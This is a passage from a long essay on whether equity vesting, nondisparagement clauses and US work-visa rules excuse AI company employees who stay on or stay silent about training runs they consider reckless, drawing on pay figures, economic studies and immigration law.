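Vested equity also gives a company leverage that it does not have over a recent hire. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic after four months, said on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, and the company had no earned units of his to hold back, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Kokotajlo had stayed at OpenAI for about two years, so he had far more to lose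 when he wanted to speak. The longer a worker stays, the more easily she may be able to afford to leave, but the more she risks by criticising the company afterwards if its terms let it take away or withhold what she has earned.

### The release in the hiring papers

The company could answer that the worker never owned the units unconditionally. She accepted papers that required her to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. On this view, the release was a condition like the vesting schedule. When she refused to sign, she failed to meet a condition she had accepted, so she had no more right to the units than someone who leaves before the cliff.

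This answer would be good if OpenAI had asked for an ordinary release. Suppose the tenant's lease required her to sign a form when she moved out, confirming she had no claims against the landlord. He could fairly hold the deposit until she signed. But if he added to the form a promise never to mention the damp, the lease would not justify holding the deposit, because she had agreed to sign a different form.

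A lawyer who goes by Vilfredo's Ghost makes the legal version of this argument in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, but warns that he or she has not seen the contracts and is not licensed in the states whose law probably applies. An employer can usually change the terms of a job at any time, because a worker has no right to continued employment and can quit if she dislikes the new terms. She does have a right to her vested units, so the company cannot attach new terms to them without giving her something new in return. On this reasoning, people who had not yet signed the exit agreement could probably keep both their units and their freedom to speak, while those who had signed were in a weaker position.

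The same lawyer sees two ways the company might still win. The hiring papers might define "general release" more broadly than people normally use the term, and the law presumes that people have read what they sign. Or OpenAI might have given departing employees some small benefit in exchange, such as a promise not to criticise them either. Contract law requires each side to give something, but not something of equal value. This may be why OpenAI left mutual agreements in force when it released everyone else.

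The moral argument does not depend on either point. If a definition on a later page let the company turn a promise not to sue into lifelong silence, the company would have disclosed the condition in a way that almost nobody would notice. Mowshowitz's corporate lawyer thought that people who sign such papers without legal advice have only themselves to blame, and that no company would withdraw a job offer because a recruit asked questions. This is partly right, since a recruit about to receive millions of dollars in equity could have paid someone to read the contract, and AI researchers are in a better position to bargain than most workers. But failing to read a contract carefully does not give the other side a right to use it for any purpose. A tenant who did not read her lease is partly to blame for being surprised by it, but the landlord is still to blame if he uses her deposit to keep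 her quiet about the damp.

If OpenAI had told every recruit plainly, "You may keep your vested units only if you never criticise us," its proposal would have been an offer. Someone who accepted would have had little reason to complain of a threat when she left, because she had already agreed to lose the units if she criticised the company. Her silence would be harder to excuse, especially if she already suspected when she joined that there might be something to warn people about.

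A departing worker with legal advice may have had more choices than OpenAI's letter suggested. The hiring papers required a release, but did not obviously require the one OpenAI had written. Her own lawyer could perhaps have drafted a plain release of claims and sent it in within the 60 days. Nobody has tested whether this would have worked, and the company could still have kept her out of tender offers. The seven-day deadline made departing workers less likely to learn of this option.

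### What the threat could excuse

OpenAI's threat to withhold vested equity cannot excuse the work that people did before they left. Most of them seem to have learned what the release contained only when they were leaving, and a clause that a worker does not know about cannot be why she stayed on a reckless training run. Even a worker who knew about it could have resigned, signed the release and kept all her vested equity, as long as she stayed silent afterward.

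The clause about dismissal is a partial exception. If the company could cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed, a worker who refused a task risked losing those units as well as her salary and unvested equity. If she knew about the clause at the time and had reason to think her manager would fire her for refusing, she might have a real excuse for doing the task. But she could have resigned before the manager acted, and then she would have faced the same choice as other departing workers about whether to sign the exit agreement.

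The threat could excuse the silence of people who signed, but how far it does depends first on what they would have lost. The demand was wrongful, so the remaining question in the two-part test is whether they had an acceptable alternative. Kokotajlo refused, but that does not show that everyone should have. His family expected to be left with a modest sum, while others may have had debts or relatives to support and no other money. Former OpenAI researchers had to choose between money that was rightly theirs and the right to speak, but few of them faced poverty, because most could find another very well-paid job.

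The excuse of those who signed also depends on what they kept to themselves. In the comments on Mowshowitz's piece, one reader was shocked that nobody had refused before Kokotajlo and put it down to greed. Another asked whether anyone would really pay millions of dollars for the right to say more critical things on social media, when in most cases hardly anyone would care. The second reader is right about most of the people who signed. Someone who left because she found the managers arrogant and the meetings long did little harm by agreeing not to say so, and the threat probably excuses her completely.

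Suppose instead that she had seen managers ignore a test showing that a model could help people make a biological weapon. Then people might die because of her silence, and the prospect of losing $2 million is not much of an excuse, even though she had earned it. She still deserves less blame than if the company had paid her an extra $2 million to keep quiet, because the money was hers and she should not have had to choose between keeping it and speaking up. She should have looked for another way to warn someone, by getting legal advice or going to a regulator. If the whistleblowers' complaint about OpenAI's agreements was right, the company had discouraged that too and bears some of the responsibility for her silence.

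Signing did not oblige anyone to praise the company. A former employee who agreed to keep quiet and then told a journalist that OpenAI's safety work was in good hands, when she believed the opposite, could not blame the agreement. Because she also had to keep the agreement secret, people who did not know she had promised never to criticise OpenAI would naturally take her praise, and perhaps even her silence, as a sign that she had no serious worries. She could have limited the damage without breaking any promise by turning down jobs in which others would rely on her to speak frankly about OpenAI, such as advising a government on AI companies.

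The excuse was also temporary for most people. After 23 May 2024, a former employee with an ordinary one-sided agreement had OpenAI's written assurance that it would not cancel her units or enforce her nondisparagement promise. She might reasonably have waited a while to see whether the company meant it, or until a lawyer told her she could rely on the memo. If she still held units, she might also have feared being left out of the next tender offer. That fear was reasonable in 2024, because OpenAI had threatened this in writing and had not clearly withdrawn the threat. It became less reasonable for anyone who later sold her units, and someone who has sold them all and still says nothing about a danger she thinks is serious needs a different excuse.

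## How much money workers lose by leaving, and whether it stops them

OpenAI's threat to vested equity made speaking out expensive, but any worker who resigned could keep her units by signing the exit agreement. A worker who resigns mostly loses equity she has not yet earned, and people disagree about how serious that loss is. She may need the money, for instance to pay off a loan or keep her children in their home, or she may only be missing out on a fortune and would still have more than most people ever will. This depends on how much she would keep, how soon she could spend it, and what she could earn elsewhere.

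### What AI companies pay

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker in 2025, which was unusually high even for a technology company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the total at 46 per cent of the company's revenue, compared with about 15 per cent for Google and an average of about 6 per cent for 18 technology companies before they went public. According to NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, OpenAI's average is about 4.5 times what Google paid in 2003, adjusted for inflation.

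Anthropic's accounts give a much lower figure, but it is a poor guide to what a worker would lose by resigning. The company recorded $1.2 billion of stock pay in 2025, according to NDTV Profit, and had roughly 2,000 employees that September, which comes to about $600,000 each. Accountants value options on the day the company grants them, so an option granted at $1.30 adds little to the total even if the share is later worth $83. They also left out Anthropic's restricted stock units until the company listed.

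The largest individual offers came from Meta, which was recruiting for a new AI lab in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. According to the Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, declined a package that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate, and Tulloch joined the company about two months later.

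Offers like these let a sought-after researcher leave one AI company without losing much, because the next one will make up for what she forfeits. They don't help a researcher who thinks every leading company is doing something reckless. She has to compare her pay with what a university or an ordinary software company would offer, and the more AI companies pay, the more she gives up by leaving. But if she resigns at month 24 with $2 million in vested units, she could lose half to tax and still have $1 million on top of whatever she earns next.

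The companies have also made it cheaper to leave early. OpenAI told staff that it would end its six-month wait for vesting, so someone who resigns after four months can keep four months' worth of her grant, whereas at Anthropic she would keep nothing. Jin and Rattner's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* predicted that the change would push OpenAI's stock pay up further.

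### What an Anthropic employee would keep

Anthropic's filings before its listing allow an estimate of how much of their equity staff would lose by resigning. NDTV Profit reports 1.77 billion shares under option, at an average strike price of $2.91, and another 1.03 billion units whose holders had not yet met the service condition. Financial Express reports that about $73 billion of the $119 billion in gains on options had vested by the end of September. If the same proportion holds at the offer price of $83, the equity divides as follows.

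| | Value after paying the strike price | Average per employee | Kept on resigning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested options | $87 billion | $16 million | Yes |
| Unvested options | $55 billion | $10 million | No |
| Units | $86 billion | $16 million | No |

On these figures, the average employee would lose about $26 million by resigning but keep about $16 million, so she could hardly claim to need the money she gave up. Both sums are approximate, because former employees hold some of the options and the table leaves out shares that staff already own.

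But few employees are close to the average. Anthropic grew from about 940 staff at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). So more than four in five had been there less than two years, and on a four-year schedule most of their equity had not vested. Early hires have most of the vested options, and options granted through 2023 had an average strike price of 52 cents.

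International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports two estimates that show the difference between total and vested equity. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96 per cent, hold equity worth more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Sacra assumed a slightly lower valuation, but its number is probably smaller mainly because it counts only vested equity. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify them. If they are roughly right, nearly everyone at Anthropic is a millionaire on paper, but almost half would not be if they resigned.

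An administrative worker may lose more by leaving than a researcher with the same equity grant. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for someone to manage executives' calendars and expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity. A researcher who resigns can often get another large grant elsewhere, but an administrator probably never will, so she would be giving up her only chance of being rich. She could still live comfortably on that salary without any equity, and she could probably find another job that pays close to it.

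A worker might also want the money for other people. Anthropic matches gifts of stock to charity, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). Staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company gives three times as much. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company gives the same amount. If the researcher joined after that date and leaves with $2 million unvested, charities could lose $1 million, half of it from her and half from the company. Giving to charity is a better reason to stay than wanting a second house, but it is a justification, so it has to outweigh the danger of the run. A gift of $1 million to a hospital would not justify helping with something she thinks could kill thousands of people.

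### Wealth that cannot pay the rent

A worker can own millions of dollars in shares and still be short of cash. Andrew Ho, the former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 in shares that he could not sell, thought it plausible that their price would fall by half. Roytburg reported that Ho advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. The two-year holding rule in OpenAI's October 2025 offer would have excluded Ho.

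Someone in Ho's position who resigned in protest would have to live on savings from her salary until she found work. If she had children and a large mortgage, that could frighten her into staying, even if she was a millionaire on paper. This is the best argument that forfeiting equity can be a hardship. But she couldn't sell the shares while she stayed either, so resigning would not deprive her of cash she would otherwise have. She would immediately lose her salary, which most people with her skills can replace within a few months.

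Ho also forfeited about $3.5 million by leaving, if his shares vested evenly over four years, since $700,000 after eight months implies a grant of about $4.2 million at that price. He left to start a business selling data for training AI models, which few people would call heroic. If people give up millions of dollars for a business idea, it is hard to see why that would be too much to ask of somebody who thinks her work may kill people. But Ho's business might make him richer than OpenAI would have, while a worker who leaves in protest usually expects to be poorer.

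Tender offers and listings turn some of this wealth into cash. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan for an offer that Anthropic completed in April, when investors bought about 180 million shares for $25.91 each. An employee who sold 40,000 shares would have received slightly more than $1 million before tax. At the November offer price, she would have received $3.3 million, so selling early turned out badly as an investment. But the sale would have given her enough money to resign without worrying about rent, which unsold shares could not have done until the listing.

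Since Anthropic's listing, its staff have had less reason to say their wealth is only on paper. Under the lock-up, someone with $2 million in vested shares could sell about $200,000 on the first day and may sell another $700,000 after the company publishes its annual results, whether or not she still works there. OpenAI employees still have to wait for a tender offer or a listing to sell their shares.

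### Leaving two months before the cliff

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, whereas the researcher with the $4 million grant was tempted to put off resigning. Axios did not report the size of Coxon's grant.

He may not have needed the money, because he still had equity in OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he had spent three years training AI models at the two companies, with only the last four months at Anthropic. If he worked at OpenAI for the rest of that time, he had probably earned more than half of a four-year grant. He also risked some of that equity's value by writing that neither company was acting responsibly, since his shares would have fallen if the public had turned against OpenAI.

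Coxon's case shows that a worker can leave two months before a cliff, though a colleague who had come straight from a doctorate, with student loans and no other stock, would have had a harder choice. His case is also little evidence of how many people a cliff keeps in their jobs, because newspapers interview researchers who resign publicly and seldom hear of those who wait until month seven. Axios noted that others who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Money may have delayed them, or they may have taken years to lose confidence in their employer.

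According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he considered Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He did not think it was cutting corners at the time, but he feared that competition would force it to. A researcher who thinks her team's next run is reckless has a stronger reason to resign than he had. If his alarm was worth giving up the grant, it is hard for her to say that nobody could expect her to give up hers, unless she has debts or dependants that he did not.

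### Speaking without leaving

More workers have spoken about the danger while keeping their jobs. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Most signatories presumably had unvested equity, and the companies were preparing to list, so a slowdown could have cost the signatories money. The letter is some evidence that equity does not stop people from saying publicly that AI is moving too fast.

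The signatories probably did not risk much, however. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly endorsed the letter, and workers have little to fear from signing something their employer supports. The letter also did not require anyone to decline a task, resign or criticise her employer, so signing it was not a refusal in the sense used here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down on its own and that most of the measures would have to apply to the whole industry. Someone who signed in July and worked on a new model in August was therefore doing what her employer wanted both times.

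The letter also gives little evidence about the people who did not sign it. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, and Anthropic had 5,300 in September 2026. Even if every signatory had worked at one of these two companies, about six in seven of their employees would not have signed. Some who did not sign may have been afraid for their jobs, but many probably disagreed with the letter, had never heard of it or did not like signing things.

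Two Anthropic researchers took a greater risk after Coxon resigned, because they posted their views while still working there, a few weeks before the company filed its prospectus. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for systems much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said, speaking for himself, that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

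Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned. This is only his impression, but it counts against the claim that staff stay because they need the money. Senior people at Anthropic have often been there longest, so they tend to have the most vested equity and can best afford to resign. If the most worried are also the richest, then something other than financial need must keep many of them there. They may think they can make the work safer, enjoy it, or want to be even richer. None of these reasons excuses staying, and only the first could justify it.

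Equity is not necessary to keep someone building AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Altman had no equity in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000. He was already wealthy from other investments and had the power of running the company, so his case is weak evidence about a junior engineer. But it does suggest that many people who cite their equity would have stayed without it.

### What studies of other industries found

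Economists have studied whether unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, mostly at large listed companies. The clearest evidence comes from a change in American accounting rules in the mid-2000s that would have made companies count unvested options as an expense. More than 700 companies avoided this by letting the options vest early. Their chief executives could then leave without forfeiting the options, and the early vesting had nothing to do with their performance or whether they wanted to go.

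*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) used this change to estimate how vesting schedules affected departures. It found that accelerated vesting raised the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily from 6 to 19 per cent. Companies had to comply at different times, depending on when their financial years ended, which makes it less likely that something else caused the increase. So unvested options seem to have kept about 13 in every 100 chief executives from leaving.

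Those 13 could have left earlier. They ran listed companies, and most were probably rich enough to retire. They stayed because staying paid well, and they left once it paid less, as one would expect if equity is an effective inducement. Showing that a worker could not leave would take further evidence about her savings, debts and other job offers.

The results for ordinary staff are less dramatic. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, studied companies that gave large option grants to employees throughout the firm. Departures fell after a grant. To check that the options were the cause, they looked at unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, which affect how much a worker would lose by leaving but not the job itself. But in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen in total, so the options had mostly delayed people who were going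 to leave anyway.

A delay could matter more in AI than in most industries. A researcher who stays at an AI company for two extra years may help train several models that she thinks are dangerous. Her company can also delay her again by giving her a new grant before the old one vests. But the finding weakens the claim that equity made it impossible to leave, since most of the people whom equity held back eventually left.

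Equity may also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted more options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. This is consistent with managers buying silence, or with staff keeping quiet because a scandal would cut the value of their options.

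There are other explanations. A company that inflates its profits looks successful, so it may hire quickly and hand out more options. Employees who have done well may also trust their managers and not look closely at the accounts. But even if the options did keep employees quiet, that would not excuse them. Rank-and-file options were usually worth far less than an AI researcher's grant, and employees who kept quiet about a fraud to protect their options did so at the expense of investors. Many people would consider them partly to blame for the fraud.

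These studies concern fraud, which is illegal and often easy to recognise. The training runs that worry AI workers most can be legal, and experts may disagree about whether they are dangerous. The sums also differ, since a chief executive may forfeit more than an AI researcher, while a clerk with a few thousand dollars in options loses much less. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI companies.

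### Staying for the money and being unable to leave

Even if almost everyone stays, that does not show that a researcher could not leave, or that we cannot reasonably blame her for staying. If a bank paid $10 million into people's accounts by mistake and nobody could trace it, many of them would keep it. We would conclude that the money was tempting and that most people are greedier than they would like to think, and the bank would still be entitled to have it back. The number who stay does affect how harshly we should judge her. If 99 in 100 decent people in her position would have stayed, she is probably not much worse than the rest of us, and those who denounce her should ask what they would have done.

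Whether workers have an excuse for staying depends on why they stay. If an economist found that equity reduced resignations equally among people like Laura, who is already rich from tender offers, and people like Tom, who is in debt, equity would have kept workers in both groups. But only Tom could say he stayed because he was afraid of not being able to pay his debts. Anyone who defends AI workers in general by citing how well equity retains them is wrongly applying Tom's excuse to Laura.

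A rising share price can make people both less likely to leave and better able to afford leaving. At Anthropic's recent share prices, most staff who worked there from the start of 2024 could probably stop working altogether after a few years.

### What evidence on AI workers would settle it

AI companies already have much of the data needed to test whether equity keeps workers from leaving, including when each worker's equity vested, when she could sell it and when she resigned. If vesting cliffs stop people from leaving, resignations should be rare in the weeks before a cliff and common in the weeks after. OpenAI shortened its cliff and later dropped it, so an economist could compare people hired shortly before each change with those hired shortly after. The comparison would show how many workers wait for a vesting date, but not whether they had to wait.

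Tender offers would give a better test of need. Under the two-year rule in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, two colleagues with similar jobs and beliefs could have had very different amounts of cash because one had received her stock a month too late. If those who could sell were more likely to resign or criticise the company afterwards, a lack of cash had probably been holding the others back; otherwise, it probably had not. Anthropic's listing allows a similar comparison between staff whose options had vested by the first day of trading and recent hires who had nothing to sell.

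Resignation records don't show who thought the work was wrong. To find out, someone independent of the companies would have to survey staff confidentially and ask how dangerous they think their work is, what savings and debts they have, who depends on their income, and what other jobs they could get. It would also help to ask whether they would resign if all their equity vested tomorrow. Some would say yes and then stay, because people are not always honest about such things, even with themselves. Following the same people for two or three years would show how many of those who said yes stayed.

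The answers could also distinguish the three views in practice. If workers who think the run is reckless stay mainly when they have debts, dependants and no cash, and leave once they can sell some shares, many of them have an excuse. If they stay at the same rate with $10 million in the bank, most of them are like Laura.

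## Whether visa holders have an acceptable alternative

A worker on a work visa who has $10 million in the bank can afford to resign, but she may still have to leave the country. A well-paid job elsewhere does not help her stay unless the new employer will sponsor her. How far the visa excuses her for working on a reckless training run therefore depends on what else she could have done to stay in the country, and how quickly.

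Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many AI researchers are in this position. The closest figures are on where researchers studied, and come from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top group working at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of the foreign graduates will have green cards or citizenship by now, so the share on temporary visas must be lower.

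### What happens when the job ends

The two visas that matter most to AI researchers are the H-1B, for jobs that require a specialised degree, and the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability. For either one, an employer usually files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services. The approval covers that employer and that job, so a worker who wants to change employers needs a new petition.

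Suppose the researcher has two years left on her H-1B when she resigns on 1 March. She has to stop working, and her employer has to notify the government. If USCIS allows her the full 60-day grace period, she can stay until 30 April. The rules are the same if her manager dismisses her, except that the company must offer to pay the reasonable cost of her trip home, according to Mondaq's *60-Day Grace Period Elimination*. She can use the grace period only once in each approved period of stay, and it ends early if her authorised stay runs out first.

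She has until 30 April to leave the country, apply for another status, such as student status, or find a new employer that will file a petition for her. An H-1B worker can generally start the new job as soon as USCIS receives the petition, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. She does not have to enter the annual H-1B lottery again if she has already won a place in it. An O-1 worker has to wait until USCIS approves the new petition, though the employer can pay for a decision within a few weeks. A worker who transferred from her company's London office on an L-1 visa can work only for that company, so a rival would have to get her a different visa.

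She cannot be sure of getting the 60-day grace period. Fragomen's *United States* (2026), an immigration law firm's account of the rules, notes that DHS may shorten or refuse it. DHS rarely did so until 2026, but refusals have become more common. If she stays without permission, the government can begin removal proceedings, and more than 180 days of unlawful presence may bar her from coming back.

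But she does not need the grace period if she finds a new job while still at the company and resigns only after USCIS has received the new employer's petition. A visa holder who wants to leave quietly is therefore freer than she may think. Declining a task or criticising the company is riskier, because her manager may dismiss her before she has found another sponsor.

### The family and the green card queue

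A worker's husband and children hold their status through hers, so they have to leave when she does unless they have their own right to stay. Her husband may also lose his job. The spouse of an H-1B worker can usually get permission to work only after the worker reaches a late stage of her green card application, and the spouse of an O-1 worker cannot work on dependent status.

A worker with a green card has permanent residence and can resign without affecting her right to stay. Most employers who sponsor a worker for a green card must first advertise her job to show that no suitable American worker is available. They then file an immigrant petition, and after USCIS approves it she waits for a green card to become available. Her place in the queue usually dates from the start of the employer's application.

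The wait is longest for people born in India and China, because the law limits the share of these green cards that can go to people born in any one country. In 2025 the government was issuing them to workers with advanced degrees who had joined the queue in about 2013 if they were born in India, and in about 2020 or 2021 if they were born in China. People born in most other countries waited much less. An Indian-born engineer may therefore depend on temporary visas for more than a decade.

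A visa holder who changes employers keeps her place in the green card queue if USCIS had approved her petition before she left. The law firm Ogletree described a 2015 DHS proposal under which an employer's withdrawal would no longer be enough to revoke a petition approved for at least 180 days, and the final rule included this protection. The new employer still has to advertise the job and file its own petition. That may soon take longer, because the Department of Labor proposed on 17 November 2026 to require employers to recruit for at least 90 days, according to Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026).

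A worker whose employer's petition is two months from approval has a reason to wait, like someone two months short of a vesting cliff. If she leaves before then, she usually loses the year or two since her employer applied, a small loss if she expects to wait more than a decade. Leaving is riskier near the end of the six years that an H-1B normally allows. With an approved petition she can extend her visa beyond that limit while she waits, but without one she may have to go home before a new employer can restart the process.

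### Staying without an employer's sponsorship

Leading researchers can avoid this dependence by petitioning for themselves, without a job offer. One route is for people of extraordinary ability. Another, the national interest waiver, is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability whose work is important to the country. Applicants for the first route can cite prizes, influential papers, reviewing other people's research, and high pay. So an AI researcher's large salary, though it doesn't excuse her, may help her stop depending on her employer.

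Even after the petition is approved, she has to apply for the green card before she can stay, and she can do that only when one is available to someone born in her country. A researcher born in France can often file both applications together, and can then normally remain while the government considers them, even if she has left her job. People born in India and China have had to queue for the extraordinary-ability route too, and in 2025 the wait was around three years. If the researcher was born in Shanghai, a petition she files for herself today would not let her stay if she were dismissed next month.

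Visa holders who have sold equity may also be able to get a green card by investing. The United States offers one to investors who put at least $800,000 into certain projects that create jobs. An H-1B worker who has made several million dollars in a tender offer could afford this. If a visa is available, she can apply for the green card while she still has her job. The investment might fail, and permanent residence takes a long time to get. Still, a rich worker who has spent years saying that her visa leaves her no choice should be able to explain why she never tried this.

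All these routes take preparation. EB1A Experts (2026), a company that sells help with self-petitions, says that if the grace period ends, "the time to prepare is before your last day of work". The company profits from this advice, but the advice is sound for anyone who already suspects she may have to refuse.

### The proposal to end the grace period

On 11 September 2026 DHS proposed to delete the regulation that creates the grace period. NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), which reproduces the official abstract, describes this as a return to the department's long-standing policy. Before 2017, a worker whose job ended was in violation of her status and had to leave immediately, whether or not she had resigned, as the law firm Littler wrote when DHS first proposed the grace period. Under the new proposal, she and her family would be out of status from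 the day after her job ended. The change would cover H-1B, O-1 and L-1 workers and several smaller groups, including Canadian and Mexican professionals. It would not affect the separate grace period for foreign students or the period of up to 10 days that some workers get when a visa runs its full course.

DHS gives two reasons. It argues that a person admitted to do a job should not keep her status once the job has ended, and that no statute requires a grace period. It also wants to save its officers work, since they may have had to check whether the grace period applied in more than 1.9 million petitions and applications between October 2017 and May 2026. They often have to guess the day a job ended from payroll records, according to Manifest Law (2026), another immigration law firm.

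The second reason is weak. Shen (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that 1.9 million is the number of cases that might have needed a check, and that DHS has not estimated how much time the change would save. Shen also expects the change to create work, because people who lose their jobs would rush to apply for visitor status, and a new employer's petition would have to wait for a decision on that application. *Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, estimates that saving officers ten minutes on every relevant filing would be worth about $3 million a year. Its central estimate of the yearly cost is $264 million, most of it lost pay.

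CCIA's members want to hire these workers, and its estimate assumes that nobody in the affected group would adapt, though many would presumably arrange the next job before leaving the last one. Its lowest scenario, based on a DHS illustration in which each worker loses two months' pay, still comes to about $22,000 per worker at the median wage of $131,000. An AI researcher could easily afford that, and losing it would hardly excuse her for anything. The estimates leave out the harm of taking a child out of school or leaving a home of ten years, which she is more likely to fear.

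IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026) reports that the public had posted 31,383 comments on the proposed repeal of the grace period by the night of 10 November, when the comment period closed. DHS had published no final rule by 25 November, so the grace period remains in force. The 2016 rule that created it took effect about twelve and a half months after it was proposed. On the same timetable, the repeal would take effect in about September 2027.

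Opponents of the grace-period proposal may sue. On 16 November a federal court in Massachusetts struck down another DHS rule, which would have set fixed periods of stay for foreign students. National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”* reports that the department had not properly weighed costs against benefits or considered alternatives. Shen and CCIA make similar complaints about the grace-period proposal, but a court would have to judge it on its own record.

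The repeal would change some kinds of refusal far more than others.

| What the worker does | With the grace period | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a different task, and her manager agrees | Her status is safe | Her status is safe |
| Resigns after a new employer has filed its petition | No gap | No gap |
| Resigns with no new sponsor | Up to 60 days to find one | Out of status the next day |
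| Declines a task or criticises the company, and her manager dismisses her | Up to 60 days to find a sponsor | Out of status the next day, on a date her manager picks |

So the repeal would do little to stop a worker from moving quietly to another job, but it would make open refusal riskier. In PTI's *Experts Warn Against Nixing 60-Day Grace Period For Foreign Workers In US* (2026), immigration lawyer Adrian Pandev predicted that employees making ordinary job changes would have a reason to tell their employers nothing until the next petition was filed, or even approved. An AI worker might likewise keep her worries about a training run to herself until she had another job lined up, by which time the run might be over.

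A worker who stays silent today cannot use the repeal as an excuse, because it has not happened. She can fairly cite the refusals that Fragomen reports, since she isn't guaranteed the full 60 days.

### How often visa holders change employers

Temporary visa holders in the United States voluntarily change jobs about as often as similar natives, according to the best-known study, Hunt and Xie's *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), which used a large survey of college graduates. But visa holders moved more often when they obtained permanent residence, and Hunt and Xie infer that applying for a green card had reduced their mobility by about 20 per cent. If 10 in 100 would otherwise have changed jobs in a given year, about 8 did.

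These results predate the grace period, and the law was then much as DHS now wants it to be. They suggest that skilled workers can usually arrange a transfer before they resign, and that waiting for a green card deters people from changing jobs more than the visa does. Hunt and Xie think that green card applicants will give up a move that would help their career, but perhaps not one that would get them away from poor pay or conditions. Someone who thinks her work is dangerous might stay, as in the first case, or leave, as in the second.

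Depew, Norlander and Sørensen (2017), in *Inter-firm mobility and return migration patterns of skilled guest workers*, studied the personnel records of large Indian IT companies with staff in the United States. The workers moved between employers a good deal, although people often describe such workers as indentured. How much they moved varied with their pay and the state of the economy. If ordinary IT contractors could find new sponsors, an experienced AI researcher should be able to, at least while companies are hiring.

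DHS's figures on job changes are weak evidence of how hard it is for visa holders to find a new sponsor. PTI's *US Proposes New Rule To Scrap 60-Day Grace Period For H-1B Workers* (2026) reports that 328,758 workers in the affected categories lost or changed jobs in the five fiscal years to 2025, and that only 5.77 per cent, about 19,000 people or 3,795 a year, had a new employer's petition. CCIA explains that DHS was counting petitions that came within 60 days after the old job ended. People who arranged a transfer before leaving would not need a petition in that period, so the figure does not mean that the other 94 per cent had to go home.

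None of this evidence covers people who refused a task. An employee who changes jobs for better pay has usually chosen a good time to leave and has a reference from her last manager. Someone just dismissed for refusing a task has neither, and other AI companies may hesitate to interview her if she has criticised her former employer in public.

### Leaving a company and leaving the industry

For most experienced AI researchers, the easiest way to leave a job and keep a visa is to move to a rival company. Rivals know the paperwork, can pay for faster visa decisions, and want people who have trained large models. If a researcher objects only to her own company's planned training run, and a more careful company will hire her, she has an acceptable alternative and her visa is a poor excuse for taking part.

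A visa holder who thinks all the leading companies are reckless needs an employer outside the race to build more powerful systems, and the law allows her to work for one. A bank, a hospital group or a carmaker can file an H-1B petition for her as long as the job needs a specialised degree related to her own, and a university can do so without the lottery. An O-1 worker has a little less freedom because her new job must be in her field of extraordinary ability, but plenty of machine learning work is unrelated to training the largest models.

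Employers outside the industry may be slower and less willing to sponsor visas. A small charity that studies AI risks may never have filed a petition, and its lawyer may take weeks to prepare one. A citizen who resigns in protest can live on her savings for a year while she writes about what she saw, but a visa holder with the same savings has to find a sponsor first or write from abroad. The rules thus make it harder for a visa holder to leave the industry than to leave one company, and hardest to become a full-time critic.

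High fees would widen this difference. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The fee generally did not apply to people who changed employers inside the United States, and according to Manifest Law, a federal court has since vacated it. If the government brought back a fee of that size and also ended the grace period, a worker who lost her job might have to go abroad, and her next employer might have to pay $100,000 to bring her back. A company that offers researchers millions of dollars in equity would readily pay that, but a university or a charity probably would not.

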